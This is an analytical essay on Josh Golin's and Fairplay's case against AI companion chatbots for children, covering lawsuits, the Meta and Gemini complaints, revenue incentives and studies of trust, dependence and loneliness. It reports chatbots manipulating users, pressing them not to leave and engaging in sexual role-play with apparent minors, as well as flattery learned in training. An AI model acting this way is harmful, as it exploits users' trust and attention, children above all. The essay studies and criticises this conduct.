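# Josh Golin's arguments against AI companion chatbots for children and teens

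## Who Josh Golin is and what he argues

Josh Golin is the executive director of Fairplay, a US nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children and against technology it considers manipulative. He argues that companies should not offer minors AI companions, which are chatbots designed or used as friends, partners or confidants. He thinks these products exploit children's trust to keep them talking, make them dependent, crowd out human contact and gather intimate data. He also thinks the public has already watched this happen with social media.

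Golin has addressed the subject mostly in press statements of a paragraph or two. The fullest reasoning is in a letter that Fairplay and dozens of other groups sent to Meta, and some of the most specific claims come from his colleagues. Golin, Fairplay and their allies agree on most things, but they do not always make the same claims.

### Fairplay and Hello Barbie

Susan Linn founded Fairplay in 2000 as the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, according to InfluenceWatch's *Fairplay*. The group first focused on products and advertising aimed at children, and later on the design of apps and platforms. Fairplay (2023) called for laws against "Big Tech's business model of manipulative design" in an annual report that opens with a message from Golin and the board chair, Angela Campbell. Golin later applied the same criticism to chatbots. He has testified before Congress twice, according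 to his speaker biography, Children and Screens' *Josh Golin*, and Fairplay co-founded ParentsSOS, a group whose members include parents who lost children to online harms.

Golin cites Mattel's Hello Barbie as a precedent. Released in 2015, the doll recorded a child's speech, sent it over Wi-Fi to a server and played back a scripted reply. Fairplay, then under another name, campaigned against the doll, and it credits its own campaign with helping to turn it into a "dud". When Mattel announced a partnership with OpenAI in June 2025, Golin called Hello Barbie a "creepy surveillance doll" and said Mattel had learned nothing from its failure. In Fairplay's *Statement on Mattel's new partnership with OpenAI* (2025), he objected to the surveillance and said that play should run on a child's own imagination. He added that AI so often invents facts or gives harmful advice that he saw no reason to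 trust the companies' "guardrails", the rules and filters meant to keep a model's output safe. The comparison is limited because Hello Barbie could only choose among lines that writers had prepared, whereas a toy with a language model composes its answers, so nobody can read them all in advance.

In November 2025, Fairplay widened the warning to AI toys in general. Veltman (2025) reported in *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* that more than 150 experts and groups endorsed Fairplay's advisory, including the MIT professor Sherry Turkle and the paediatrician Jenny Radesky. Fairplay singled out several toys, including a robot named Miko with the tagline "Built to be your new best friend". In response, Miko's maker said that the robot processes facial images on the device and has a physical camera shutter. Curio, which makes a talking plush toy, said that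 parents can monitor conversations. Veltman noted that Mattel had yet to announce a product with OpenAI and that the first ones would not be for children under 13.

### How an AI companion works

Chatbots date back to 1966, when a program called ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by matching keywords in what a person typed to scripted replies. Its conversations soon became repetitive or incoherent. Current chatbots run on large language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Developers then train the models further by rewarding the responses that people prefer. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes both steps. The second step can also teach a model to flatter, because people often like to hear that they are right.

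To turn such a model into a companion, a developer first gives it a persona, usually a written description of a character's name, history and way of speaking. The software places this description before the conversation so that the model replies in that character's voice. The developer then adds memory. A language model retains nothing between conversations, so the software stores earlier messages, or notes on them, and includes the relevant ones with the user's new message. A bot can then ask on Thursday about the exam a teenager mentioned on Monday. This does not require a larger or more capable model.

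The last ingredient is a style that invites further talk. A companion may profess affection, agree readily, end its replies with questions or start a conversation itself. Two adults at KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, tested a companion bot playing Jacob Black, a character from the *Twilight* novels. When they stopped answering, it sent several unprompted messages to draw one of them back. One test of one bot cannot show how common this is, but it illustrates the kind of feature Golin objects to.

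Some products exist mainly for this purpose. Character.AI let users talk with customisable characters and had more than 20 million monthly users in 2025. Replika advertises a friend without "judgment, drama, or social anxiety" and lets users choose a relationship status. The makers of general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude do not market them as friends, but these chatbots talk in a conversational tone, can recall earlier exchanges and often do not steer away from emotional subjects. The Congressional Research Service concluded that using them as companions raises similar issues.

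An AI companion can be defined by what a company designed or by what a child does with the product, and the two definitions give different answers about ChatGPT. Bills in Congress also differ on this point. Some define a companion by its primary purpose, and others by whether it simulates a lasting relationship. Golin himself uses the terms "bots", "AI companions" and "relational chatbots". The last is the most exact because it specifies the relationship and excludes homework help.

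### From one lawsuit to a demand on Meta

Golin developed his position on chatbots in response to particular scandals. On 10 December 2024, he commented on a second lawsuit that the law firm Social Media Victims Law Center had brought against Character.AI. The suit alleged that a chatbot had encouraged a teenager to kill his parents, which he did not do. In the statement, published by Fairplay (2024), Golin accuses the company of a "rush to extract young people's data and sow addiction". He objects to "uncontrolled experiments" on children and to parasocial relationships (one-sided attachments like those people form with celebrities or fictional characters) with bots that "their developers cannot control".

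At that point he wanted the court to stop Character.AI from targeting children and to make it give up its algorithm, but he did not ask for a general ban. He used the case to press for the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill to place safeguards on platforms that young people use. In the statement, he also claimed that the company was trying to addict its users, but he offered no evidence beyond the lawsuit.

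Five months later, the target was Meta. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported on hundreds of test conversations with companion bots on Meta's platforms, some of which engaged in sexual role-play with accounts presented as belonging to minors. Some bots played children, and adults could engage in sexual role-play with them too. The *Journal* also reported that Meta had loosened its limits on sexual content to make the bots more engaging, although its own staff had warned about the effect on minors. Meta dismissed the tests as manufactured. Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to demand that the company stop any chatbot from having sexual or romantic conversations with minors.

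The coalition went further in its letter of 7 May 2025, published by Fairplay (2025). In it, more than 80 organisations told Zuckerberg to stop offering "all AI-powered social companion bots" to anyone under 18, and to withdraw any companion that simulates a child or teenager for users of every age. The signatories included the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank; Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group; the National Center on Sexual Exploitation; the Electronic Privacy Information Center; Common Sense Media; Mental Health America; and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Few demands on technology companies have such broad political support, which helps in Congress but isn't evidence of how companions affect children.

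The press release was worded more loosely than the letter. Fairplay's *Over 80 organizations call on Meta to stop harming kids with AI* (2025) uses the term "AI chatbots" in its headline, which read literally would include Meta's general assistant as well as its personas. The letter doesn't make clear whether it covers the assistant too. One of its examples of a companion bot is a conversation with what it calls Meta's "AI helper".

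Most of the new facts in the letter concern sexual content, which Meta could in principle have removed while keeping the companions. To rule out that response, the coalition made two broader arguments. First, the signatories wrote that human-like bots are "wholly inappropriate for minors" because minors are more likely to become emotionally dependent on them. They cited studies of adults who had become dependent and struggled with real-life interactions, and reasoned that children are less equipped to cope. Second, they said state lawsuits over Instagram had revealed that Meta knew its design features harmed minors' sleep, mental health and relationships, and that its researchers had looked for growth opportunities in the immaturity of the teenage brain. They concluded that no promise from Meta about guardrails or parental controls would be enough.

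In the press release, Golin said more bluntly that "AI companions replace crucial human interaction and are unfit for kids", "especially" when the company behind them allows simulated sexual contact between adults and children. He thus treats Meta's conduct as an aggravating factor, but his objection to AI companions doesn't depend on it.

Less than a year after arguing for an injunction against one app, Golin called for rules covering the whole industry. When Character.AI said in October 2025 that it would close its chatbots to minors, he responded in Fairplay's *Statement on Character.AI's Pledge to Prevent Kids from Using Its Chatbots* (2025). He welcomed the company's recognition that "relational chatbots are not safe for minors" and asked for a legal standard that would bind every AI company.

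### The argument in six premises

No one of these statements contains the whole argument. Put together from Golin's words and those of Fairplay and its allies, it runs like this:

1. Companies profit from engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product. Fairplay's *Campaigns* page has the general version, that Big Tech depends on getting children "hooked". The Meta letter has the specific one, that companions form parasocial relationships in order to drive engagement.

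2. Children trust what talks to them. The clearest statement comes from Rachel Franz, a Fairplay programme director, who told Veltman that AI toys engender "false trust and friendship" in young children. She was speaking of toys and small children. Golin's warning about parasocial bonds carries the thought over to teenagers and apps.

3. Trust and loneliness become emotional dependence, in which a child relies on a chatbot for comfort so heavily that stopping is distressing or other support falls away. The coalition asserted this of minors in general. Golin's word is "addiction", and his statements on Character.AI, Meta and Mattel do not mention loneliness. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch do, in After Babel, where they list relief from loneliness among the industry's familiar promises.

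4. Dependence displaces people. Golin says this himself, in the remark about "crucial human interaction". In Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House* (2026) the staff attorney Brendan Bouffard named the people he had in mind: parents, teachers and friends.

5. The conversations yield intimate data. This was the first charge in Golin's statement of December 2024, and Character.AI's later history bears on it. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its users' accounts and chat logs up for sale, with an opening bid of $10 million. State attorneys general, 42 of whom moved to block the sale, said that 2.1 million of the accounts belonged to minors, as Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reported.

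6. The same firms have already failed children. Golin said in October 2025 that companies such as Instagram make announcements under pressure and "have usually failed to live up to their promises". This fits Meta far better than it fits Character.AI, a start-up that had no social network behind it.

The conclusion is that companies should not offer AI companions to minors until someone has proven them safe. But Fairplay's current AI campaign, *Childhood Made by Humans*, uses the words "proven safe" about generative AI in schools, where Fairplay wants a five-year pause for testing. Golin calls companions "unfit for kids" without setting a condition or time limit, and a product could pass every safety test and still take up hours he thinks children should spend with other people. The conditional position is easier to defend because it requires only a serious possibility of harm, whereas the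 unconditional one requires the harm to be real and hard to design away.

Golin's claim about data does not depend on his other premises. Even if every conversation were good for the child, the logs would still exist, and a bankrupt company could try to sell them. But taken alone, the claim justifies only a rule about data. A company could fully address the concern by deleting its transcripts each night, and a child could still be just as attached to the bot.

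Trust, dependence and displacement are related, but more loosely than the word "become" suggests. The claim about dependence relies on the one about trust, because a child who regarded a chatbot as a kind of calculator would be unlikely to depend on it for comfort. Displacement can happen without either. A child who could easily stop using a chatbot might still spend two hours a night on it that would otherwise have gone to friends. But if a teenager would have spent those hours watching videos alone, the chatbot hasn't displaced any time with people.

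Golin's claims about profit and past conduct are about companies, and neither shows that a companion harms anyone. Publishers of novels also profit from attention. But the claims give him a reason to reject the natural response to any risk companions may carry, which is to repair them with time limits, filters and parental controls. The companies' record is the reason he and the coalition give most often. His other reason, which gets less notice, is that developers cannot control what their bots say, as he claimed of Character.AI and again of Mattel and OpenAI. If that is true, even a well-meaning company or a charity with no advertisers or shareholders could not make the repairs.

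Without the data claim or the firms' history, there would still be a case for keeping companions from minors, but it would be weaker. The case needs at least one plausible psychological harm, either dependence or displacement. It also needs a rule that is not among the six premises, that sellers must show a product is safe before a child uses it. Golin implies this rule when he speaks of an "uncontrolled experiment", since experiments on children require safeguards agreed beforehand. Someone who thinks a product should stay on sale until it is shown to be harmful could accept most of his premises and still reject the ban.

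People who are less hostile to the product can use that rule to reach a conclusion close to his. AIBM (2025), the American Institute for Boys and Men, judged the evidence on companions weak, the potential benefits significant and the risks high, and it asked regulators to change the default from "ship then see" to "prove then scale". The Congressional Research Service likewise found that much of what is known about people's interactions with these chatbots comes from short-term studies or from the companies. Fairplay (2026) in effect conceded that the research is unfinished when it announced in February that it was joining a coalition to document AI's psychological harms. As long as direct evidence about children is this limited, the expectation of harm depends heavily on the first premise, that a company which earns more from longer conversations will build a bot that is hard to leave.

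## Whether AI companions repeat the business model of social media

Golin drew the comparison with social media most directly on 2 May 2025, the week before Google planned to open its Gemini chatbot to children under 13. In a statement published by Fairplay (2025), he said that the companies behind social media and YouTube were "in an arms race to get kids addicted to their AI companions". He asked lawmakers to ban companies from offering such products to children.

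Golin counted Gemini as a companion, though it is a general-purpose chatbot. Google had suggested to parents that children use it for homework or for making up stories, songs and poetry, according to The Record's *New Google program targeting children with AI chatbot*. The label matters because Golin compares companies' incentives, and Gemini, Character.AI and Instagram earn money in different ways. He gave no evidence about what Google earns from Gemini or hopes to earn from children, so his argument rests on how such businesses work in general.

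### How attention becomes revenue

A social media company gives its product away and sells advertisers access to its users. The longer someone scrolls, the more advertisements the company can show and the more it learns about what that person might buy. In 2024, Meta earned 99% of its $164.5 billion in revenue from advertising. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a discussion paper for the European Policy Centre, Goutbeek (2026) describes how such a business usually develops. Investors pay for a good free product until enough people have joined. The company then turns to serving advertisers, often making the product worse for its users, who stay because leaving would cut them off from their friends.

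Companion apps rely on a wider mix of revenue sources. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six popular apps. Five sold premium extras, and three of those five also carried advertising. Character.AI adopted advertising later, but its ad revenue rose from $0.5 million to $2.5 million a month in 13 months, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*.

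General-purpose chatbots have started to carry ads too. In January 2026 OpenAI announced advertising on the free version of ChatGPT and promised to label the ads and keep them separate from the answers. Goutbeek doubts the promise will last. He points out that Facebook once promised users strong control over their data but stopped keeping that promise as the commercial incentives grew.

### What each kind of revenue rewards

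Advertising rewards longer use, but less reliably for a chatbot than for a social network. Showing another post costs a social network almost nothing, whereas a chatbot company pays for the computing behind every reply. Its costs therefore rise with every conversation, as PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) explains. An extra message is profitable only if the advertising around it brings in more than the reply costs.

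Character.AI seems to have fallen well short of that. It was losing $8 million a month even with $2.5 million in ad sales, and computing made up 45% of its costs. If those figures cover the same months, its total costs were at least $10.5 million and its computing costs at least $4.7 million, nearly twice its ad sales. The comparison is rough, since some of that computing served paying subscribers. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reported that the company had made its product worse and was still losing money. That resembles the decline Goutbeek describes in social media, except that Character.AI wasn't profitable.

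Subscriptions create a different incentive, rewarding attachment more than hours of use. The company collects the same fee whether a user chats for ten minutes or three hours, and the longer chat costs more to compute. A subscriber who rarely logs in is in theory the most profitable, but people tend to cancel what they don't use, so the company needs subscribers to feel that they would miss the bot.

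Companies make money from paid extras when a user strongly wants something at a particular moment. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, cites a woman who discovered her husband had spent $10,000 on purchases for a virtual girlfriend. Few children could spend that much without a parent's card, so a company's commercial reasons for keeping a child talking are more likely to be advertising, data and the prospect of a loyal adult customer.

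ChatGPT's ads give OpenAI a direct reason to prolong teenagers' conversations only if teenagers see the ads. If OpenAI keeps ads out of minors' accounts, a long conversation with a 15-year-old uses computing power and brings in no advertising revenue. The teenager would still be using a product that OpenAI also designs for people who see ads.

Goutbeek thinks attachment matters especially for chatbots because they lack the network effects that hold people on social media. Someone can switch chatbots without losing any friends, but may stay if they see the chatbot itself as a friend. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, users who had bonded with it protested, and the company restored it within days. Replika likewise reversed its removal of erotic role-play after users described something close to mourning. These episodes show how strong the attachment can be, but not that either company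 set out to create it. Design does appear to contribute, since chatbots with a relationship-oriented style produced more attachment in a randomised trial of 3,532 people that Goutbeek cites.

People scrolling through a feed expect ads, but someone confiding in a companion chatbot may take a product tip as a friend's advice. Figueroa wants the law to ban undisclosed promotion in these conversations. That ban would not cover labelled ads shown outside the chatbot's answers, which a company could still target using what a user had confided. Goutbeek quotes a researcher who warned, when resigning from OpenAI, that people tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and that nobody yet understands how ads based on these disclosures might manipulate them.

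### What the apps do when a user says goodbye

An incentive to build something doesn't prove that anyone has built it. The best evidence about the products themselves comes from De Freitas, of Harvard Business School, and his colleagues. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23% included a farewell, and the share passed half in the most involved ones. A farewell is a sign that the user is about to leave, and the software can be designed to respond to it.

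The researchers then tested how six apps responded when a user said goodbye. In each of 200 trials per app, they had GPT-4o write the user's side of a short chat, sent a goodbye after four exchanges, and recorded the reply. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply included pressure to stay, such as a complaint that it was too soon to leave, an expression of hurt, a hint at a secret, or a description of grabbing the user's arm.

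| App | Carried ads | Replies that pressed the user to stay |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | 31% |
| Character.AI | No | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app whose maker is a public benefit corporation. With Flourish included, the share is 31%. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressing them to stay, which fits the idea that a company's aims shape its bot. But among the other five apps, the use of pressure did not closely match how the apps made money. Chai, which carried ads, pressed users to stay less often than Replika, which had no ads. The researchers also could not tell whether developers had written these tactics into the apps or the models had learned them in training.

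To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues built their own companion and had 1,161 adults talk to it for 15 minutes. They told each participant to say goodbye, and the bot answered with a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. After the polite farewell, people on average stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the bot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. With the other four tactics, they stayed for 42 to 63 seconds.

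The paper's claim that engagement rose "by up to 14×" refers to the number of messages, which started from a very low base. The most effective tactic kept people in the chat for about 80 more seconds. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people continued, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of those who wrote back, 75% repeated that they were leaving. The participants were paid volunteers who said goodbye on instruction, so the experiment can't measure how often such a reply from a chatbot would keep someone from dinner or sleep.

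In a further experiment with 1,160 adults, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after 5-minute and 15-minute conversations. This complicates Golin's argument that trust leads to dependence and dependence keeps the child talking, because the bot held people's attention with an ordinary cliffhanger before a relationship had time to form.

Another result supports Golin. The researchers showed 1,137 adults a goodbye exchange from an imaginary app and asked whether they would stop using it. On a 100-point scale, the intention to quit was 46 after a neutral reply, 43 after "one more thing", 70 after a needy reply and 74 after the bot pretended to restrain the user. The most effective way of delaying people, "one more thing", therefore did not measurably increase their intention to quit, so customers' complaints would not reliably make a company stop using it.

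Every participant in these experiments was an adult. The researchers suggest that adolescents may be more vulnerable and leave the question to future work.

### Gemini and children's data

Golin's concern about data led to a formal complaint. On 21 May 2025, Fairplay and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, sent letters with dozens of co-signatories to Google and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. They asked Google to suspend Gemini for children under 13, and the FTC to investigate whether Google was breaking the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which governs collecting data from under-13s.

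In Fairplay's *Advocates, child development experts urge Google to halt Gemini AI rollout* (2025), Golin said the FTC must hold Google accountable if the company went ahead with a technology "it admits may not be safe for kids". Google had warned parents only that Gemini can make mistakes and that children might come across content their parents would not want them to see.

The legal argument is about consent. Google had emailed parents who used Family Link, its system for managing children's accounts, to say that Gemini would soon be available to their children. Google said it would notify parents when a child first used Gemini, and that they could turn it off. If a parent did nothing, the child could use the chatbot.

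COPPA's rules require a company to notify parents and obtain "verifiable parental consent" before it collects a child's personal information, and again before it makes a "material change" to practices they have already accepted. In EPIC's *Potential COPPA Violations in Google's Rollout of AI Chatbot Gemini to Children* (2025), the coalition called a chat service for children "a clear example" of such a change. On this view, parents who had approved a supervised Google account had not also approved a chatbot that invites open-ended conversation, and their silence could not count as consent.

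Companies can often dispute whether they knew a user was a child, but Google could hardly do so here because it had written to parents about their children's accounts. The coalition's claim about a material change is weaker. The coalition did not compare what parents had originally accepted with what Gemini would collect, and it wrote in its letter to Google only that the launch "likely" qualified.

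Google declined to comment when The Record asked about the complaint, but it had already said it would not use children's data to train its AI. In Fairplay's *Suspending Gemini Rollout Due to the AI Chatbot's Unaddressed, Significant Risks* (2025), the coalition objected that Google had not identified any safeguards against using the data internally for other purposes or sharing it. It also accused Google of shifting its responsibility onto parents by asking them to warn children not to enter sensitive information. A seven-year-old may struggle to follow that warning, especially if they think the chatbot is a person.

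The FTC does not appear to have ruled publicly on the complaint. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early 2026 Google was the only one of five major chatbot providers to admit children under 13, and that its policy required a parent's consent through a supervised account. Google may have changed its procedure, or it may consider the existing Family Link consent sufficient, which the coalition disputes.

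In September 2025 the FTC began a broader inquiry and requested information from seven chatbot providers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. The commissioners wrote in the FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information* that they would study how companies "monetize user engagement", process what users type and share data with third parties. Much like Golin, they reasoned that children may reveal more to a product that talks like a trusted friend, and that companies may then sell or exploit what they learn. They also acknowledged generative AI's educational uses. The inquiry is a study, not an accusation, and its questions cover much of what outsiders would need to test Golin's claim. In October 2026 the agency sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, but these concerned a separate matter, safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI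 over safety incidents*).

Chatbots that officially exclude young children do little to turn them away. Between December 2025 and January 2026, Figueira and colleagues ran 1,050 test conversations with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity, many of them in the voice of a child aged 5 to 11. None of the chatbots blocked the user, even though they estimated the age correctly 93% to 99% of the time when the user gave an age or school grade. When the user gave only indirect clues, accuracy rose from 19% to 42% as the conversation went on.

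The researchers argue that a child's stated age gives the company "actual knowledge" under COPPA, which would oblige it to act. Under the FTC's more cautious guidance, such a disclosure may count in certain circumstances. The test shows that the companies could collect data from children they claim to exclude, but it did not trace what they stored or did with the conversations.

A company that goes bankrupt may try to transfer such records to a buyer. In its bankruptcy, Character.AI argued that its privacy policy already allowed it to transfer user data, according to anoni.net's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog and 39 states asked for an independent privacy ombudsman. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it.

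On 2 December 2026 Character.AI announced a winning bid of more than $32 million for the platform. The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that chat histories would move to the new owner so that users could keep their accounts, but that no under-18 accounts or data would be included. The court still has to approve the sale, and hearings are due on 7 and 8 December. Excluding minors' accounts and data is a real concession to the states that objected. But it can protect only the children the company has identified as children, which may leave out those who signed up with a false birth date.

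### Where the comparison breaks down

A private conversation with a chatbot has no public feed, follower count or classmates who might ignore a teenager's post. Much of the criticism of Instagram concerns comparison with peers and contact with strangers, and neither arises when a teenager is talking only to a bot. Teenagers can also delete a companion app without losing human friends, but may well lose some if they leave the platform where their classmates make plans.

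The products also have different uses. A child can ask Gemini to explain fractions a second time, and Google gains little from prolonging the explanation if each reply costs money. Ambrose (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that many chatbot bills copy ineffective remedies from social media, such as age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, so that children keep access to useful tools. This objection is strongest against treating Gemini as a companion. It is weaker for an app designed solely to offer a relationship, where helping the user is harder to distinguish from prolonging the conversation.

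Google's record with children gives Golin good reason to distrust the company. In a 2019 settlement, the FTC alleged that Google knew children were using YouTube, failed to remove them and showed them targeted ads without their parents' consent. But his charge against the "same companies" does not apply to Character.AI or Replika, the apps most clearly built for companionship. His concern about data does not depend on the comparison with social media.

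Golin's claim that companies are trying to get children "addicted" goes further than the evidence. Goutbeek reports that the average Character.AI user spends 93 minutes a day in conversation, but heavy use alone does not establish addiction. De Freitas and colleagues also note that companion apps lose many of their users over time. It is easier to support the narrower claim that companies can profit from attachment and that some companion apps put emotional pressure on people who try to leave. The researchers left general-purpose chatbots out of their audit, so even this claim does not extend to Gemini, the product that prompted Golin's statement.

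## What the evidence shows about trust, dependence and friendship

To support his case, Golin also needs evidence that children trust chatbots too readily, come to depend on them and lose human contact because of them. Researchers have studied children's trust in chatbots directly, though mostly in small or brief studies. Nearly all the experiments on dependence and lost contact involve adults, and the evidence on minors comes mainly from surveys.

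### Trust in a talking machine

Fairplay and its co-signatories made the claim about trust most fully in their May 2025 letter to Google about Gemini, which does not name Golin. They wrote that children have difficulty telling a chatbot from a human and that chatbots can "easily trick a child" into trusting them. The studies cited in their footnotes all predate ChatGPT.

In one footnote, the coalition links to an account of a 2010 experiment by the psychologist Vikram Jaswal and colleagues, in which an adult repeatedly misled three-year-olds about which of two cups hid a sticker. The children soon learned to ignore the arrow when she placed it on the wrong cup, but they kept believing her when she told them aloud. The coalition also cites a 2017 study in which Druga and colleagues let 26 children aged 3 to 10 play with two smart speakers, a toy robot and a simple chatbot. According to the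 coalition's summary, children were likely to treat such devices like a person. It also quotes a study of smart speakers in family homes as finding that young children became emotionally attached to them.

These findings probably apply to a six-year-old using Gemini. If small children treated a clumsy smart speaker as a person, they are likely to treat a fluent chatbot the same way. The coalition also says that attachment can displace real-life contact in extreme cases, but a play session with 26 children could not show that.

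The findings apply much less well to teenagers. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. Half did not trust information or advice from AI companions, 27% trusted it somewhat, and 23% trusted it quite a bit or completely. This highest level of trust was more common at ages 13 and 14 (27%) than at 15 to 17 (20%), which fits the idea that credulity fades with age, although the difference is modest.

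The best experiment on minors compares two ways a chatbot can talk to a student. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, recruited 284 US parent-child pairs, with children aged 11 to 15. Each person read two short conversations between a chatbot and a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot spoke like a friend and promised to always be there. In the other, it was supportive but said that AI has no feelings. Both versions encouraged the student to talk to the group.

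Of the children who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67% chose the friendly version and 14% the plainer one. Parents were twice as likely as children to choose the plainer one. On a five-point scale, the children rated the friendly chatbot higher for emotional closeness (3.62 against 2.83) and trust (3.95 against 3.64). The closeness result held up when the researchers adjusted for children's earlier AI use and diagnoses, but they do not list trust among the results that did.

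Kim and colleagues measured reactions to a page of text, so their study doesn't show what happens after months of conversation. Still, their results suggest that "trust" doesn't quite describe what worries Golin. A 14-year-old can doubt a chatbot's facts, know that it is software and still feel close to it. Robb and Mann found that a third of teenage users had at some point discussed something important or serious with an AI companion instead of a person.

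### How many young people use companions

The most quoted figures on the subject come from a survey for Common Sense Media by Robb and Mann, who found that 72% of US teenagers had used an AI companion and 52% did so at least a few times a month. The survey defined companions as digital friends or characters for personal conversation. It gave Character.AI and Replika as examples but also counted ChatGPT or Claude when teenagers used them "as companions". Robb told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers may have confused companions with ordinary chatbots despite the definition.

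The share is much lower for specific uses. A third of all the teenagers used companions for some social purpose, though this included practising conversation (18%). Only 12% sought emotional support, 9% treated the bot as a friend and 8% used it for romance or flirting. Asked for their reasons, 30% of users said entertainment and 6% said that it made them feel less lonely. A ban on companions would therefore affect many teenagers who are only playing with them. The group Golin worries about most is still large, but it is probably closer to one in ten teenagers than to three in four.

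Common Sense Media also campaigns on the issue. When it released the survey, its chief executive, James Steyer, spoke of "a generation that's replacing human connection with machines" (*Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, 2025). The survey does not support this. Among teenagers who used companions, 80% spent more time with friends than with the AI, and 6% spent more time with the AI. But those figures can't rule out displacement, because a girl who halved her time with friends to talk to a bot could still spend more time with her friends than with the bot.

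Gallup and a research centre at Boston Children's Hospital have since surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, so the sample includes many adults. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported that a third had used AI as a companion. About 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not. The researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains both.

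### Why lonely users do not prove that companions cause loneliness

A hypothetical group of 100 teenagers, 20 of whom are lonely, illustrates the difficulty. The lonely teenagers are more interested in companion chatbots, so half of them use one, compared with a quarter of the others. The chatbots have no effect on anyone.

| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 companion users | 10 | 20 | 33% |
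| 70 non-users | 10 | 60 | 14% |

In this example, users are more than twice as likely to be lonely, although the companions had no effect on them. But a survey could show the same numbers if the companions were harmful. Suppose 30 teenagers took up companions at random, about four of them already lonely, and the companions then made six more lonely.

The same problem affects the best recent survey of younger children. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17. Among daily AI users, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. "AI" here includes search summaries and homework tools, so the gap isn't specific to companions. The report also warns that a single survey cannot show whether AI use leads to loneliness or loneliness leads to AI use.

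### What experiments and follow-up studies found

Researchers can get around this by deciding at random who uses a chatbot. The most favourable results come from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard, who also ran the study of goodbyes. Talking to a companion reduced adults' loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. In a week-long study, the relief recurred from day to day. Feeling heard explained much of it. These results show that the comfort is real, but a week is too short to show what happens to someone's friendships.

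A four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI in 2025 was longer and less encouraging. Fang and colleagues had 981 adults use ChatGPT every day, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. These variations made little difference. But people who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. People who trusted it more also tended to be more dependent, which fits Golin's view that trust leads to dependence. However, participants chose how long they talked, so the lonelier ones may simply have talked more.

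A third trial, reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), found little sign of harm. It assigned 183 people to talk to a companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. People who start using a companion because a researcher asked them to may be less likely to become dependent on it than people who went looking for one.

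In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adults who already used Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were using chatbots more intensively at follow-up spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people reported lower well-being. Golin would expect this pattern.

The links were weak, though. A difference of one standard deviation in intensity of use was associated with a difference of 0.17 standard deviations in time spent with people. The estimated indirect effect on well-being was about 0.02. The researchers measured in-person contact only at follow-up, so they cannot show that it had fallen. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later.

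The results on dependence are also mixed. People who used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them, and came to use them more for companionship. But 108 of the 439 had stopped altogether, and people who had come for companionship were no more likely than others to continue, as one would expect them to be if companions were as addictive as Golin suggests.

The strongest evidence for displacement comes from a trial of AI assistants rather than companion chatbots. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The longer break reduced loneliness modestly. A difference of that size would arise by chance about 3 times in 100, and loneliness was still lower two weeks after people went back to AI. Participants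 on the longer break also met more people in person and spent more time socialising during it.

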